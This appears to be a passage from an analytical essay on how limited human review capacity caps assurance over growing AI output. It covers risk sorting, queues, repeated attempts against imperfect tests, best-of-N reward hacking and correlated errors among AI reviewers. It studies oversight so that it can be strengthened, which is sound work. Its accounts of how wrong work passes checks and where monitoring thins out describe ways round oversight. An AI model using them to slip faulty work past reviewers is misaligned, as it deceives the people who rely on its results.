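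The claim that each output takes human time is less secure. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, defends it by arguing that any meaningful check requires inspecting at least some fraction of the work, so human effort grows in proportion to output. A better AI agent lowers the effort per decision but doesn't change the proportionality. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that caught most of its own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, yet doubling the task still doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges building the proportionality into the model, so the simulations could hardly have shown anything else. They do show that a better agent lets the same people handle about 2.3 times as much output, but this is a one-time gain. Liang's main exception is work that can be checked mechanically, such as a proof.

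An output can also take more human time than its review, because the same people may have to repair failures that the review misses. In an example from *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a review takes half an hour, but the average AI output takes 51 minutes of human time because 15% of outputs contain an error that escapes review and needs fixing later.

Hiring and fatigue can both change how much review people can do, but suppose for now that it stays fixed. The fourth premise compares an output with what the same output would have been like after review. It doesn't imply that unreviewed outputs, as a group, fail more often than reviewed ones, because a company may choose to leave its safest work unreviewed.

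### The checked share and the throughput limit

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for how far the checked share falls. Let G be the number of outputs, κ the human capacity that checking one of them takes, and V the human capacity available. Let m be the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. The checked share is then

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}.

In Gan's illustration, machines can do 20% of the checking and there are enough people for half of the human load, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles, the same people cover a quarter of the human load, and the checked share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The share falls by a third rather than a half because machine checking grows with output. It never falls below m, however large G becomes, and it stays at 1 if machines can do all the checking.

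Gan states that this is only a capacity constraint. It leaves out how often unchecked outputs are wrong and how reviewers divide their attention, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 could be harmless or disastrous.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, brings in the failures, in a paper about patent offices, courts and journals that anyone can flood with submissions. Naito uses V for the number of outputs, L for the reviewer time that each one needs and C for the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only while

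V × L ≤ C.

Past that point, reviewers skip some outputs or review all of them less thoroughly. Either way, the probability d that someone catches an error falls. If a share p of outputs contain an error, Vp(1 − d) faulty outputs go undetected. This is the earlier formula for undetected failures, except that d is now an average over all outputs, including those nobody reads.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. It may be most useful for drawing attention to the errors an institution does see, which number only Vpd. Managers learn about failures from that number, which can stay flat while the number of undetected errors rises.

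### A thousand reviews a week

Suppose a company's reviewers can do 1,000 full reviews a week, 1% of outputs contain a failure, and a full review finds 80% of failures. With 1,000 outputs a week, there are 10 failures. Reviewers catch 8, and 2 escape. With 2,000 outputs, there are 20 failures, but reviewers can read only half the work, so they still catch 8, and 12 escape. With 10,000 outputs, they catch 8, and 92 escape. A manager who counted the failures found in review would see 8 a week in all three cases.

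Up to 1,000 outputs, each extra output adds 0.002 undetected failures on average, which is the 1% chance of a failure times the 20% chance that a reviewer misses it. Each output beyond 1,000 adds 0.01, because nobody reviews it. The number of undetected failures added by each output therefore rises fivefold at the limit of review capacity and then stays constant, whereas on Ricardo's farm the yield from each dose of capital fell steadily.

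Whether and how far assurance falls depends on the measure. The number of undetected failures rises without limit as output grows. The failure rate among outputs in use rises from 0.2% towards 1%, the rate with no review, so a customer who buys one output faces at most five times the original risk. The upper bound that reviewers can put on the AI system's failure rate barely changes, as the rule of three implies.

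### Shorter reviews for everything

The kink comes from the assumption that reviewers give each output a full review or none. They could instead divide their time evenly among the outputs. Let t be the time spent on an output as a fraction of a full review, and suppose that a review of length t finds a share 1 − e^(−1.609t) of failures. The constant is set so that a full review finds 80%, as before. Bartolucci and Vivo use a curve of this shape too, but theirs also allows for errors that no amount of review would find.

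| Outputs per week | Undetected failures, full reviews only | Undetected failures, time spread evenly | Failures caught, time spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 36.2 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 85.1 | 14.9 |

Spreading the review time across all outputs helps because reviewers find 55% of failures in the first half of a review and only another 25% in the second half. With the time spread this way, one more output adds about 0.005 undetected failures just past 1,000 outputs, 0.008 at 2,000, and nearly 0.01 at 10,000. The number added per output still jumps at the limit, but by less, and then rises gradually, which is much closer to the pattern on Ricardo's farm.

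All of this depends on the shape of the detection curve. At 2,000 outputs, spreading review time across all of them catches more failures than fully reviewing half of them only if a half-length review finds more than half of what a full one finds, or more than 40% of failures. That may be realistic for typing errors or missing tests. But if a reviewer needs twenty minutes to understand a change before noticing anything wrong with it, those first minutes find nothing, much as the first outlay of Turgot's farmer is mostly lost. If a half-length review finds only 30% of failures, 14 escape at 2,000 outputs, which is more than would escape if half the outputs got full reviews and the rest went unread.

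Reviewers may not divide their time evenly even when that would be best. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence, though from an AI reviewer rather than people. It had a Claude model check AI drafts against lines in company accounts, with the costs of checking and of mistakes set out in the prompt. Almost every review checked everything or nothing, and the model switched between the two near the break-even point. Effort averaged over many reviews followed a smooth curve that no single review followed. A company that estimated its detection curve from averages could likewise mistake that curve for how its individual reviewers behave.

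### Whether this is diminishing returns at all

Extra AI outputs add to the reviewers' work rather than helping them do it. A better comparison than Ricardo's tenant is therefore a farmer who acquires more fields but no more labourers, and has more weeds at the end of the summer. Measured by undetected failures, even the first output makes matters slightly worse, so there is no positive return to diminish.

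The law of diminishing returns holds within each review. The reviewer's time is the variable input and the output is the fixed input, so a reviewer finds less in each extra minute spent on the same output. When AI output grows, reviewers spend less time on each output, and more of their hours go to the early, productive minutes. In the table, the same weekly hours catch 8 failures at 1,000 outputs and 14.9 at 10,000. This makes reviewers almost twice as productive, but the work they let through is much less safe.

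AI labour does have diminishing returns if the product is useful work rather than assurance. A company that uses only fully reviewed outputs gets at most 1,000 usable outputs a week, however many its AI systems produce. The marginal product of AI labour is one usable output up to that limit and zero beyond it, which means the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and human review is zero.

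Suppose instead that the company uses every output, reviewed or not, and that each output is worth £10 and each undetected failure costs £2,000. Within review capacity, one more output brings £10 and an expected loss of £4, for a net gain of £6. Beyond capacity, the expected loss is £20, so the company loses £10 on every further output. With these failure rates, unreviewed output loses money whenever a failure costs more than 100 times what an output is worth. If a failure costs only 50 times what an output is worth, the company still gains from each further output, even though undetected failures keep rising.

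### The verifiable share of the economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which human verification is the scarce input. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is w × t/S, where w is the verifier's wage, S is the verifier's experience and t is the time until anyone can tell whether the result was good. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. A task can therefore be expensive to verify even when the result takes five minutes to read, because someone has to be responsible for the result until its quality is known.

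Firms automate a task if an agent costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to verify it if the cost of verifying is within a verification budget. Tasks that meet both conditions make up the "Safe Industrial Zone", and their share is called the verifiable share, s. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where competition still pushes firms to use agents.

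Agent labour, A, enters production only after multiplication by s. The verified part adds to routine human work, and the model then combines this total with human steering and verification, using an elasticity of substitution of 1. Agent labour is a true input here, and human verification a complement to it, so with verification fixed, the law of diminishing returns applies in its ordinary sense. The unverified part causes a loss of resources that Catalini and colleagues call the "Trojan Horse" externality:

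X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)A,

where τ is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely agents follow human intent.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts interact. It leaves out capital and routine human work, sets human verification at 1, weights the two kinds of labour equally, and uses s = 0.5 and τ = 0.9. Output is then the square root of 0.5A, and the loss is 0.05A. With 50 units of agent labour, output is 5 and the loss is 2.5. With 200 units, output doubles to 10, but the loss quadruples to 10, leaving no surplus. The surplus peaks at 50 units, after which more agent labour reduces it. Diminishing returns alone would not cause this decline, which also requires a loss that grows in step with volume.

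Catalini and colleagues also write that verification leaves realised economic value "strictly capped". Their production function doesn't imply this, because an elasticity of 1 sets no ceiling. Value would be capped only if the elasticity were below 1, or if the verifiable share shrank as fast as agent labour grew.

The model also assumes that unverified work adds nothing to production, even if it is perfectly good. That assumption is harsh, since 99% of the unread outputs in the example of 1,000 reviews contain no failure. The value of s depends on which kinds of task people can afford to verify, so doubling the volume of the same tasks leaves it unchanged. Catalini and colleagues address the shortage of reviewer hours that concerns Gan and Naito only in their prose discussion of experts. They argue there that verification can't keep pace with agent labour, that "rationing and sampling is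 inevitable", and that beyond some volume more deployment lowers the share of work that people effectively verify.

The equations do add a reason for the AI systems themselves to get worse. In the model, alignment needs continual oversight and settles at T/(T + ηg), where T is the human time spent on oversight, g is the gap between the share of tasks that agents can do and the share that people can verify, and η is how fast agents drift when nobody corrects them. With T at 0.1 and η at 1, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers alignment from 0.5 to 0.2. Alignment never reaches zero while some oversight continues, because the gap can't exceed 1. Catalini and colleagues postulate this relationship without estimating it, so it is best read as a warning that p, the share of faulty outputs, may not stay constant when people check less.

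### Better AI

If AI systems improve, p may fall, but it has to fall by a larger factor than output grows to keep undetected failures constant. In the example, doubling output from 1,000 to 2,000 leaves 1,000 outputs with no review, and undetected failures become 2,000p − 800p, or 1,200p. To bring that back down to 2, p has to fall from 1% to 0.17%, so the AI system has to become six times as reliable. For a tenfold increase in output, it has to become 46 times as reliable.

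The requirement is so high because the company began exactly at the limit, where every output had a review that removed most of its risk. A company already far beyond the limit has less protection to lose. If it goes from 10,000 to 20,000 outputs, undetected failures rise from 92 to 192, and an AI system slightly more than twice as reliable would offset the increase. Improvement in AI therefore helps least when a company first outgrows its reviewers.

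In Naito's example, applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. This assumes that the detection rate stays constant. If the agency had already been at capacity, the detection rate would fall, and with reviews as good as those in the example, harmful approvals would rise more than fivefold.

Reliability could still improve fast enough to keep up with the growth in output, since a sixfold improvement is plausible for a technology that changes within months. But that improvement would also give companies a reason to produce more and to give AI work where failures do more damage.

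### Sorting by risk

Reviewers can check the riskiest outputs instead of choosing at random. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. In one example setting, it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of the harmful ones. With a score that good, the 1,000 reviews at 10,000 outputs would cover 60 of the 100 failures, and reviewers would catch 48 of them. Undetected failures would fall from 92 to 52.

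Sorting by a perfect score would still leave 20 undetected failures, because reviewers miss a fifth of the failures they look at. For the same reason, it would leave 4 undetected failures at 2,000 outputs, twice as many as before output doubled. At best, sorting makes undetected failures grow in proportion to output rather than faster.

Meta also uses the score to let some changes into its code with no human review. The system, RADAR, first checks where a change came from. A source of AI-written changes needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals, and it has a daily limit. The change's risk score must then place it in the safest 5% by default if a person wrote it, or the safest 50% if it came from a trusted automated source. An AI reviewer must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and the change must pass automated tests. RADAR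 has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

At Meta, the changes that people didn't review failed much less often than the rest. This suggests that RADAR sorts changes well. It is weaker evidence about the value of human review, because RADAR's changes were easy ones, and nobody knows how often they would have failed if people had reviewed them too.

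The danger is that the sorter may label a high-risk change as low-risk, so that it skips the careful review it needs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this drawback as potentially critical. Reviewing a random sample of outputs labelled low-risk would help reveal such mistakes, but slowly. If reviewers spend 100 of their 1,000 weekly reviews this way and find no failures, they can conclude only that the failure rate among these outputs is below about 3.75%. The true rate in the example is 40 in 9,000, or 0.44%.

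Ordinary human review of unflagged work can catch some of the errors that an AI detector misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that the detector flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the error target with a weak detector and 21 with one that caught every detectable error. When people also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 and 27 jurisdictions met the target, respectively. The extra reviews made the outcome depend less on the detector, but they also took more of the human time that flagging is supposed to save.

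Even a very good sorter only postpones the shortage if output keeps growing. Naito calculates that permanently removing 95% of the load on reviewers delays the shortage by 11.4 years if the load grows by 30% a year, and by 4.3 years if the load doubles every year.

### Letting a queue form

A company could also refuse to use any output until someone has fully reviewed it. In the example, 2 failures a week would then get through whatever the volume, and extra output would only add delay. At 2,000 outputs a week, the backlog grows by 1,000 a week. After a year it reaches 52,000, and a new output waits another year for review. Delaying a product feature only costs money, but delaying a security patch is itself a risk.

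Naito proves a version of this result. A cap on reviewers' hours protects the depth of each review no matter how much work arrives, but the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also limits what enters the queue. If demand grows at a compound rate, the share of work it admits has to fall towards zero. Naito still prefers this to the alternative, because people can challenge a visible rule about what gets reviewed but not a gradual loss of attention.

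A queue doesn't protect quality by itself, however, because reviewers respond to it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of reviewers' time in use. This factor is 9 when reviewers are busy 90% of the time and 99 when they are busy 99% of the time, so delays become severe before output reaches capacity. Each minute spent on one draft then holds up everything behind it. The model's reviewers weigh that cost and read a draft only if its probability of containing an error is above

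θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of holding up the queue, K is the cost of an error that escapes and κ is how quickly review finds errors. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread and the rest get less time.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common. Reviewers have more to check, the queue lengthens, and the error probability above which a draft gets reviewed rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a one in four chance of containing an error would have been reviewed before the change but is not reviewed after it. Scrutiny falls because the reviewers in the model are minimising total cost, which includes delay, not because they are tired or careless.

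Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar result for a company that decides case by case whether to accept an AI system's answer or send it to an expert. The best threshold for sending a case rises with the backlog and falls when the AI system becomes less reliable, so the extra risky cases wait in the queue for a while. Beyond a certain load, no policy can meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite. If the standard lets 40% of outputs skip human review, 1,000 reviews a week can support about 1,667 outputs. If the AI system deteriorates and only 10% can safely skip review, the limit drops to about 1,111.

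The shortage of reviewers therefore reduces speed rather than safety only if a rule sets the depth of review and reviewers and their managers can't relax it under pressure. Bodkin and colleagues propose one such rule. Independent auditors would select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they could. Auditing a sample would take few hours, but a team that understands its work well may still overlook a failure in it. The proposal would also mean reversing a habit that has already formed in some places. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

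## Many attempts against one imperfect check

A company can also use AI labour to make many attempts at a single task and keep one that passes a check. It throws most of the output away, so its reviewers don't face the growing volume of work described in the previous section. If the check is a set of tests, people only have to write it once and can then run it on a million attempts. But the check gets no better as the attempts multiply, so this method may not get around the shortage of reviewers.

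### Why the number of attempts drops out

Suppose that an attempt is right with probability a, and that the check passes right work with probability s and wrong work with probability f. (In the terms used earlier, f is one minus the detection rate.) The AI system keeps trying until something passes. On each attempt, the work is right and passes with probability as, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − a)f. Otherwise the check rejects it, and the next attempt starts with the same odds. Work that passes is therefore right with probability

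as / (as + (1 − a)f).

The number of attempts affects only whether anything passes, and it does not appear in this formula. If q = as + (1 − a)f is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of getting correct work is this chance multiplied by the value of the earlier formula, so it can never exceed that value.

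Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard task are correct, and the check passes 90% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. Then 0.9% of all attempts are correct and pass, while 4.95% are incorrect and pass, so only about 15% of the work that passes is correct.

| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | Right work passes | Wrong work passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 7% | 38% |
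| 50 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 85% |

Wrong work passes the check on 5% of tasks with one attempt and on about 80% with fifty, even though the detection rate is 95% in every row. Each attempt adds about 6% fewer right answers than the one before, so AI labour has ordinary diminishing returns by that measure. But each attempt also adds 5.5 times as much wrong work as right work.

The formula also applies to a human reviewer, but an AI system can't submit a thousand versions to someone with limited hours. In this one respect, scarce review capacity protects a company. More often, tests filter the attempts and people review whatever passes. In the example, 85% of what reaches them is wrong. If they accept all the correct work and catch 80% of the failures, only 48% of what they approve is correct. The share would be lower if failures that pass the tests were also harder for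 people to catch.

### Easy tasks, exact checks and comparisons

The share of passed work that is right depends heavily on a, the chance that a single attempt is right. If the AI system gets a task right 80% of the time, the same check makes passed work right 98.6% of the time, and at least one of three attempts passes in 98% of cases. Retrying is therefore fairly safe when the system fails only occasionally, but dangerous when it usually fails. For passed work to be right 95% of the time when a is 1%, f, the chance that the check passes wrong work, would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

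If the check is exact, as a sound proof checker is, the false-pass rate f is zero and everything that passes is right. Wrongly rejecting good work then only means more attempts are needed. If 1% of attempts are right (a) and the check passes 90% of those (s), 50 attempts succeed on 36% of tasks and 500 succeed on 99%. Returns diminish, but extra attempts don't make an accepted result less likely to be right.

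A checker that compares attempts with each other can also avoid the ceiling. If a = 1% and a right answer beats a wrong one 70% of the time, a ten-round knockout tournament among 1,024 attempts has a 24% chance of producing a right winner. Twenty rounds, with about a million attempts, raise that chance to 96%. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the chance of failure in such a tournament falls exponentially as both the attempts and the comparisons per pair increase. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that differences between two answers also help to show where an error lies.

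But the tournament works only if right answers usually beat wrong ones on the task. If one wrong answer is more persuasive than the right ones, extra rounds make it more likely to win. In a set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of eight AI judges.

### Experiments with repeated attempts

The best-known demonstration of repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now weak. In it, a model tried each of a set of real software issues up to 250 times. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The tests were therefore both the check and the measure of success, so a wrong patch that passed them would have counted as a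 success.

On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues measured separately how often an AI system produced a right answer and how often it selected one. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the system had to select its answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A hundred times as much AI labour therefore added less than one percentage point, although the attempts nearly always included a right answer.

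Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used short programming tasks with a basic set of tests, which served as the check, and a much more thorough set, which served as a proxy for correctness. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

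Better models do not by themselves solve this problem. Iyengar reanalysed results from 17 models on the same kind of task and found that f rose with ability. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. With s = 100%, a model that is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5% produces passed work that is right 88% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time and has an f of 31%, the figure is 97%. Still, a company that measured its check's detection rate on last year's model would overestimate the rate for this year's. For checks that give a score, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the pass mark for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no mark to reset.

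Some checks in current use barely distinguish correct work from faulty work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built software in stages and usually ended a stage when tests they had written themselves passed. Of the stages that ended this way, 52.7% also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply an s of roughly 77% and an f of roughly 70%. Some failures came from mismatched names or types that kept the hidden tests from compiling, rather than from faulty logic, so f may be somewhat lower for serious mistakes. Even so, an agent that retries until its own tests pass learns very little about whether its work is correct.

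### Keeping the highest score

Many checks give a score instead of a verdict, and the company keeps the highest-scoring of N attempts, a method called best-of-N. More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but they also push the choice towards extreme scores, where the scoring model may be least reliable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 attempts, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A scoring model can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the attempts it selects.

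Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" scoring model played the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. Gao and colleagues then picked the answers that the imitators scored highest and checked what the gold model thought of them. True quality rose and then fell, while the imitators' scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality followed

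R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the AI system would ordinarily produce, and d² is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the scoring model. Each further unit of d adds α − 2βd, so returns diminish from the start and turn negative once d passes α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. That sixtyfold increase only moves d from 2.4 to 3.2, which is why the decline can take so many attempts to show.

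They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the imitator's training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, the imitator will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Under their assumptions, random error in the scores would make the gains smaller than expected but would not reverse them. Their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for systems that can.

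Larger scoring models and more labelled comparisons softened the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the comparisons matter. In their model, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the d² of the previous formula. For best-of-N, K grows roughly as log N. Once it passes log M, extra attempts buy nothing unless someone supplies more comparisons. This is close to the case of Ricardo's farm, with a fixed stock of judgements in place of the land, and taking the minimum of two terms means that the elasticity of substitution is zero.

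Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with up to 8,192 attempts. The predicted curve fitted well, even when they made a third of the labels wrong. It also implies steeply diminishing returns to the judgements themselves, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. But the judgements again came from a scoring model instead of people, so nobody has yet shown that human judgements follow the same curve.

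Whether quality falls or levels off depends on the scoring errors. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad work, more attempts never lower quality. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, quality levels off, and if they are much more common, it eventually drops back to that of a random attempt. If the errors are largest on the worst work, the selected answer can be worse than a random one.

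Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the same question as a race between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

N = exp(D² / (2V²)),

where D is the gap between the average scores and V is the difference between the standard deviations. With D = 1 and V = 0.5, this happens at about 7 attempts. With V = 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A modest error in estimating V could therefore lead a company to allow hundreds of times too many attempts.

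Declines seem to be uncommon in practice, at least with moderate numbers of attempts. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scoring model, with 32 answers to each question, and found that the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, they found no clear decline when the scoring model could see the question. When one model saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 attempts and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. They also prove that improvement up to the number of attempts tested doesn't guarantee improvement beyond it, because a flaw in the top thousandth of scores hardly matters until there are about a thousand attempts.

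Several methods can reduce the errors that get past an imperfect check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers. With this penalty, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept improving with more attempts, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. Choosing at random among the high scorers is less effective, and brought only modest gains for robot-control models in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A company can also improve the check itself. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers collected wrong patches that had passed the tests and used them to create 493 new tests on 143 tasks, so that the same mistakes would fail next time.

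### When another attempt does harm

Suppose right work is worth B and wrong work that passes the check does harm C. Ignoring the cost of computing, another attempt is worthwhile only if work that passes on that attempt is right with probability greater than C/(B + C). If every task is equally hard, that probability is the same for every attempt. In the first example it is 15%, so attempts are worthwhile as long as C is less than about a fifth of B. Even a thousandth attempt is then worthwhile, though it adds very little. If C is larger, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

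Real tasks vary in difficulty, and this is what can turn a good first attempt into a bad fifth one. Easy tasks pass early, so the tasks still waiting for a pass are mostly hard ones, on which a pass is more likely to be a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It gets 87% of attempts right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on hard ones. The check passes all right work and 25% of wrong work. These figures give the following results:

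| Attempts allowed | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted | Chance that work passing on the last attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 42% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | falls towards 37% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the company should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is the limit, and at ten times, the company shouldn't use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues found that when the ratio of harm to benefit was four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested. For some models, the risk rose much more slowly with each attempt, and at low ratios those models could usefully try many more times. The researchers could not explain why the risk rose more slowly for these models.

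If an answer passes a check only after many attempts, that is a reason to doubt it. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check, and the share of wrong answers grew with the number of attempts needed to pass. AI judges underestimated the problem. A company could record the number of attempts before each pass and send answers that took many attempts to a person, but the reviewer can't see that number if the system reports only its final answer.

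Capping the attempts also takes up human time. In the table, a company that allows only one attempt accepts less than half as much wrong work as it would with no limit, but it leaves a third of its tasks unfinished. These are mostly the hard ones, which people then have to do themselves or check more carefully.

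## AI systems as additional reviewers

A company can also use AI labour for the review itself. This use is the closest to adding doses of labour on Ricardo's farm. AI reviewers are cheap and fast, so a company could add them almost without limit. How much each one contributes depends on what people still have to do and on whether it finds anything the earlier ones missed.

### Filtering, assisting and replacing

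An AI system can filter outputs by reading all of them and passing only the ones it flags to people, who judge those and never see the rest. This is roughly how Anthropic's reviewers end up reading 50 transcripts a week. An AI system can also assist people who still read every output, for example by marking suspicious passages. Or it can replace people on some outputs, as RADAR does at Meta when it merges low-risk code changes. People then decide which outputs the AI system may handle alone and occasionally check whether they chose well.

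The company in the earlier example produces 10,000 outputs a week, 100 of them faulty. Its reviewers can do 1,000 full reviews a week and find 80% of the faulty outputs they review. The company now adds an AI reviewer that flags 80% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. We assume for now that its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes people make.

| Arrangement | What people still do | Undetected failures | Undetected failures with a flawless AI reviewer |
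|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | Review 1,000 outputs | 92 | – |
| AI filters for people | Judge the flagged outputs | 36 | 20 |
| AI assists people | Review 1,000 outputs with AI comments | 90.4 | 90 |
| AI replaces people on 9,000 outputs | Review the other 1,000 and choose what AI handles | 20 | 2 |

The filter flags 575 outputs, of which 80 are faulty and 495 are good. People have time to read them all, and they recognise 64 of the faulty ones. AI assistance raises people's detection rate to as much as 96%, but only on the tenth of the work that they read, so it hardly helps a company this far beyond its review capacity unless it also makes reading faster. Replacing people with the AI system lets the fewest failures through, but the system also rejects about 450 good outputs, and nobody corrects those mistakes.

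The last column shows the limit on what better or more numerous AI reviewers can achieve while the human reviewers stay the same. This limit differs greatly between the three arrangements, so an estimate of the returns to AI review in one tells us little about the returns in the others.

### Blind spots that every AI reviewer shares

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, and half of the faults it misses are invisible to every AI reviewer. Of the remaining 90% of faults, each reviewer misses a ninth, independently of the others. If a fault escapes only when all k reviewers miss it, the share that escapes is

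10% + 90% × (1/9)^k.

| AI reviewers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Equally correlated errors, no blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| No limit | towards 0 | never below 10% | towards 0 |

With a shared blind spot, the second AI reviewer catches about nine more faults in every hundred, the third catches one more, and all the later ones together catch about a tenth of a fault. Returns also diminish in the other columns, but there a company can lower the miss rate as far as it likes by adding reviewers.

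The usual way to describe shared errors is the correlation between them, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally accurate reviewers always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two reviewers accept the same false claim. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

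p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 20%, the joint error rate is 4% + 16% × ρ, so the 11.1% in the table corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.44.

The last column has the same correlation, but no fault is completely invisible. Faults range smoothly from obvious to very hard to see, distributed so that k reviewers miss 1/(1 + 4k) of them. A company that tested its AI reviewers only in pairs couldn't distinguish this case from a shared blind spot, even though a tenth reviewer would help only in this case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves more generally that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail at once.

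Adding AI reviewers can even reduce the number of failures caught. Suppose people review only the outputs that at least one AI reviewer flags. If the AI reviewers' false alarms are independent, two of them flag about 1,050 outputs a week and three flag about 1,500. The third adds one faulty output and nearly 450 good ones. If people can read only 1,000 flagged outputs a week and pick them at random, they catch 64 failures with one AI reviewer, 67 with two and 48 with three. Once someone notices the problem, the company can easily avoid most of this loss by having people start with the outputs that several AI reviewers flagged.

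### How often AI systems fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

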